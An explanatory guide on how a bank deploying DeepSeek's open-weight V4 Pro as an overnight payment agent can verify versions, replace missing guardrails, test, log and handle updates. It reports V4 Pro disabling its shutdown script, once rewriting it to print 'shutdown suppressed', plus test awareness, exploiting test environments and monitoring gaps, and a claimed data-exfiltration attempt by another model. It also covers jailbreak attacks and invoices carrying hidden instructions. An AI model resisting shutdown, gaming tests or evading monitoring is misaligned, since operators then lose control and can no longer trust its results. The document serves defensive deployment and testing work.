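Suppose the bank from the earlier examples downloads DeepSeek's V4 Pro and uses it as an agent that matches incoming payments to invoices overnight. The agent can read files and run commands on one of the bank's servers. Several organisations have published safety results for V4 Pro, but the bank can use those results only if it runs the same model in roughly the same way as the testers did.

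### Which version it is

The name "V4 Pro" covers at least two sets of weights, one from April 2026 and one from August. CAISI evaluated the model in April and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the August version as the official release. This version replaces a preview and adds a module for faster text generation. NVIDIA also states that it did not develop the model, so customers would have to ask DeepSeek about its training.

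Model names on an API are even less reliable. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek planned to answer every request for "deepseek-v4-pro" with the smaller V4.1 Flash from September 14. A bank that compared its downloaded copy of V4 Pro with the API after that date could unknowingly have been comparing two different models.

The bank can identify its copy by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the hash matches that of DeepSeek's own file, the bank has the weights DeepSeek published. If it doesn't, the bank needs to find out who compressed or fine-tuned the model, and how. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified several times, and that any one party can introduce harmful behaviour. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically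 to disable their safeguards.

The bank should also record the system prompt, the compression method and the program that runs the model, because the same weights can behave differently when any of these changes.

### Which safeguards are missing

The bank can then compare its copy with a typical hosted service:

| Safeguard on a developer's service | In the downloaded copy | What the bank can use instead |
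|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present, but easy to weaken | Its own tests after each change |
| System prompt | Missing | Its own instructions |
| Filters on requests and answers | Missing | An open filter model |
| Account checks and rate limits | Missing | Staff logins and limits on each account |
| Logs, and people who review them | Missing | Its own logs and a named reviewer |
| Knowledge of attacks on other customers | Missing | Notices from the developer and security groups |
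| Quick return to an earlier version | Missing | A stored copy of the last version that passed its tests |

### DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much the missing protection matters. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise the findings. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations, of which 16 tested what the model could do, 13 how it tended to behave and 7 how well it resisted attacks.

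*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test that drew the most attention. The model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off when its task was done. It disabled the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with DeepSeek's guardrails on. In one of the cases without guardrails, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

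In 1,000 such cases, the model would disable the script 400 times without guardrails and 120 times with them. The guardrails therefore prevented

$$\frac{400-120}{400} = 70\%$$

of the incidents. Someone who downloads the weights and adds nothing loses that whole reduction. The other 120 incidents would happen even with the guardrails on, so a customer of the hosted service could not rely on the shutdown script either.

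These percentages may be imprecise. Faisal points out that the public summary leaves out the number of cases, the prompts and the model's permissions. For a measured rate $p$ from $n$ independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 cases in each condition, the true rates could plausibly range from 26% to 54% without guardrails and from 3% to 21% with them. With 1,000 cases, the ranges would shrink to 37–43% and 10–14%. The guardrails probably helped at either sample size, but the 70% figure could be quite inaccurate if Concordia ran only a few dozen cases.

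A larger problem is that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded runs. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in deployment, or it might treat the script as a puzzle it is meant to solve, so Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the result. The 40% figure is good evidence that the model can disable a shutdown script and sometimes does, but it doesn't predict how often the bank's agent would do so.

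The wording of the instructions may matter more than the guardrails. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, ran a similar test on a later model, V4.1-Flash-1017. Blanco (2026), in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, reports that this model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was coming. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to between 2% and 2.56%. The models and tests differ, so these results don't show that one sentence works better than DeepSeek's guardrails. But the bank controls its own system prompt and can easily add the sentence.

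The bank can also put the shutdown control where the agent has no permission to change it, which is more dependable. The night operator could stop the whole virtual machine from a separate account. The agent might still try to edit a script, but the edit would not keep it running.

### Testing the bare model

The bank should first test the weights without any filters, on an isolated machine with invented payments. It can then add its own instructions and filters one at a time, repeating the same tests after each addition. The results show what each one contributes and how the model would behave if a filter crashed.

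The isolated machine should record every network connection the model attempts. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) reports a claim by the AI company Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Still, the check takes little effort, and a bank would want to know about any such attempt, whatever its cause.

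Well-known benchmarks are a reasonable start, but many models now do so well on them that the scores provide little information. The hosting company Ubicloud found that three of the four models it tested refused 96–99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a common test of refusals. V4 Pro did worse overall, averaging 78.9 across its five scores, compared with 93.5 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its scores ranged from 59.0 to 95.4, so a bank that looked only at the highest would greatly overestimate the model's overall performance.

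Deliberate attacks reveal more. In Concordia's tests, attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's responses reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject, and most in biology. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle too.

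Concordia also found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. That is reassuring about criminal misuse, but the bank mostly needs to know what the agent might do with access to payments. The bank's tests should include invoices with hidden instructions, such as an order to replace the supplier's account number, and ordinary cases, such as two customers with the same name.

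Somebody should read a sample of the transcripts as well as the scores. Concordia noticed that the model tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. An agent that found the answer file for the bank's invented payments would get an excellent score without matching any invoices.

A small public body may not have the staff to build all this. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a shared set of tests designed around the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, with results for V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Shared tests help compare models, but they can't cover the body's own tasks. ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the AI Act may need their own safety tests before they use DeepSeek's weights for high-risk purposes, whatever DeepSeek tested before publication.

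### Changes that call for a new test

A downstream party can adapt the list of changes after which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to retest the affected parts of a model:

| Change | Example at the bank | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fine-tuning on last year's payment records | Refusals, honesty and questions in the app's exact format |
| Training method | Rewarding the agent for matching payments quickly | Whether it skips checks or hides mistakes |
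| Architecture or compression | A 4-bit version for cheaper hardware | The full set, on the compressed version |
| Tools | Permission to send emails | Hidden instructions and leaks of customer data |
| Autonomy | Working all night without approval for each payment | Shutdown, long tasks and recovery from errors |
| Release mode | Opening a staff tool to customers | Jailbreaks, filters and account limits |

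The bottom three changes are easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. A clerk may notice a misread invoice while the agent can only make suggestions, but the same mistake costs money once the agent can send payments by itself. The team that grants the new permission may not have tested the model, so the approval form should include a field for a test result.

Retesting only the affected parts saves work, but it relies on someone correctly guessing which parts those are. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken seemingly unrelated refusals. Running a short, fixed set of tests after every change, and longer tests only after larger changes, would catch some of the wrong guesses. The bank should also retest when somebody publishes a new method of attack, even if the bank has changed nothing.

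### Replacing the filters and the logs

Open filter models can partly replace a developer's own filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in 2025, takes a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language and decides whether a message or conversation breaks it. To forbid promises of loan approval, the bank could therefore add a rule to the policy instead of training a new classifier. Because gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it decides, it is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier. The bank might use a small classifier on everything and send only the doubtful cases to gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian come with ready-made categories of harm, which are less work to set up but may not match the bank's rules.

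These filters check text, but an agent can also do harm through its actions, as in the shutdown test, where the harmful step was an edit to a file. The bank would need to check the agent's commands before they run, and ordinary access permissions are better suited to that than a language model. The filters can also miss a fraud spread over many conversations, and attackers can practise against them privately because anyone can download them. The bank should test its filter too, including how often it blocks honest customers.

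Logs have to cover prompts, answers, commands, filter decisions and the model version. They should go to a system that the agent can't edit. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model at the time could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. The logs will contain customers' financial details, so the bank also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

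### Who handles incidents and updates

The bank needs a named person on every shift who can stop the agent without waiting for approval. Another person should watch for new versions and reported flaws, and decide how quickly the bank must respond. If the agent starts sending duplicate payments at 2 a.m., the operator should stop it before diagnosing the problem. The bank can then return to the earlier version it stored, if that version doesn't have the same flaw.

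V4 Pro shows why someone has to watch for updates. Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one, but a bank that downloaded the April weights keeps running them until it replaces them. If it has fine-tuned the April version, it will probably have to repeat the fine-tuning and tests on the August version, which a busy team may put off for months.

Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in a model with 100,000 copies in use and publishes corrected weights. If operators update 60% of the copies, the other 40,000 still have the flaw.

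The number of people still exposed depends on which 40,000 copies remain flawed. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 copies belong to large hosts with 100,000 users each, and every other copy has 10 users, for a total of about 6 million people. If all 50 hosts update, the flawed copies reach 400,000 people, or about 7% of users. If only 25 do, the flawed copies reach about 2.9 million, nearly half. A developer with limited time should therefore contact the large hosts first.

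There appear to be no real figures on how many operators install fixes to open-weight models. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai gives no rate and warns only that a fix depends on downstream developers choosing to adopt it, which nobody can guarantee. Download counts are a poor substitute because one company may download the same file many times, while another may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. The counts also don't show which version each company is running today.

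### Finding modified copies

Fixing a model's original weights doesn't fix the versions that other people have already made from them. Model-sharing sites can list a modified version under its original if the uploader names the original, as many do. The list will miss versions whose uploaders leave the name out, carelessly or on purpose, and versions that never leave a company's own servers. Fingerprints can reveal some of the undeclared versions on public sites, but not the private ones.

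Developers can also look for indirect signs. The framework suggests monitoring publicly hosted modified versions, sharing warnings about incidents, and studying misuse of similar closed models for clues to what people may be doing with open ones. These methods can reveal a type of misuse, but not how many copies are involved. Casper and colleagues regard the difficulty of seeing how open models spread and are used as a serious obstacle to studying their risks.

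A downstream party can make sure that warnings about a model's flaws are more likely to reach it. The bank can follow the original model's page and, if the developer accepts contact addresses, give the developer one for security notices. If the bank publishes a modified version, it should name the exact original, give the original's hash and describe the changes, so that someone who finds a flaw in the original can tell which other models to check.
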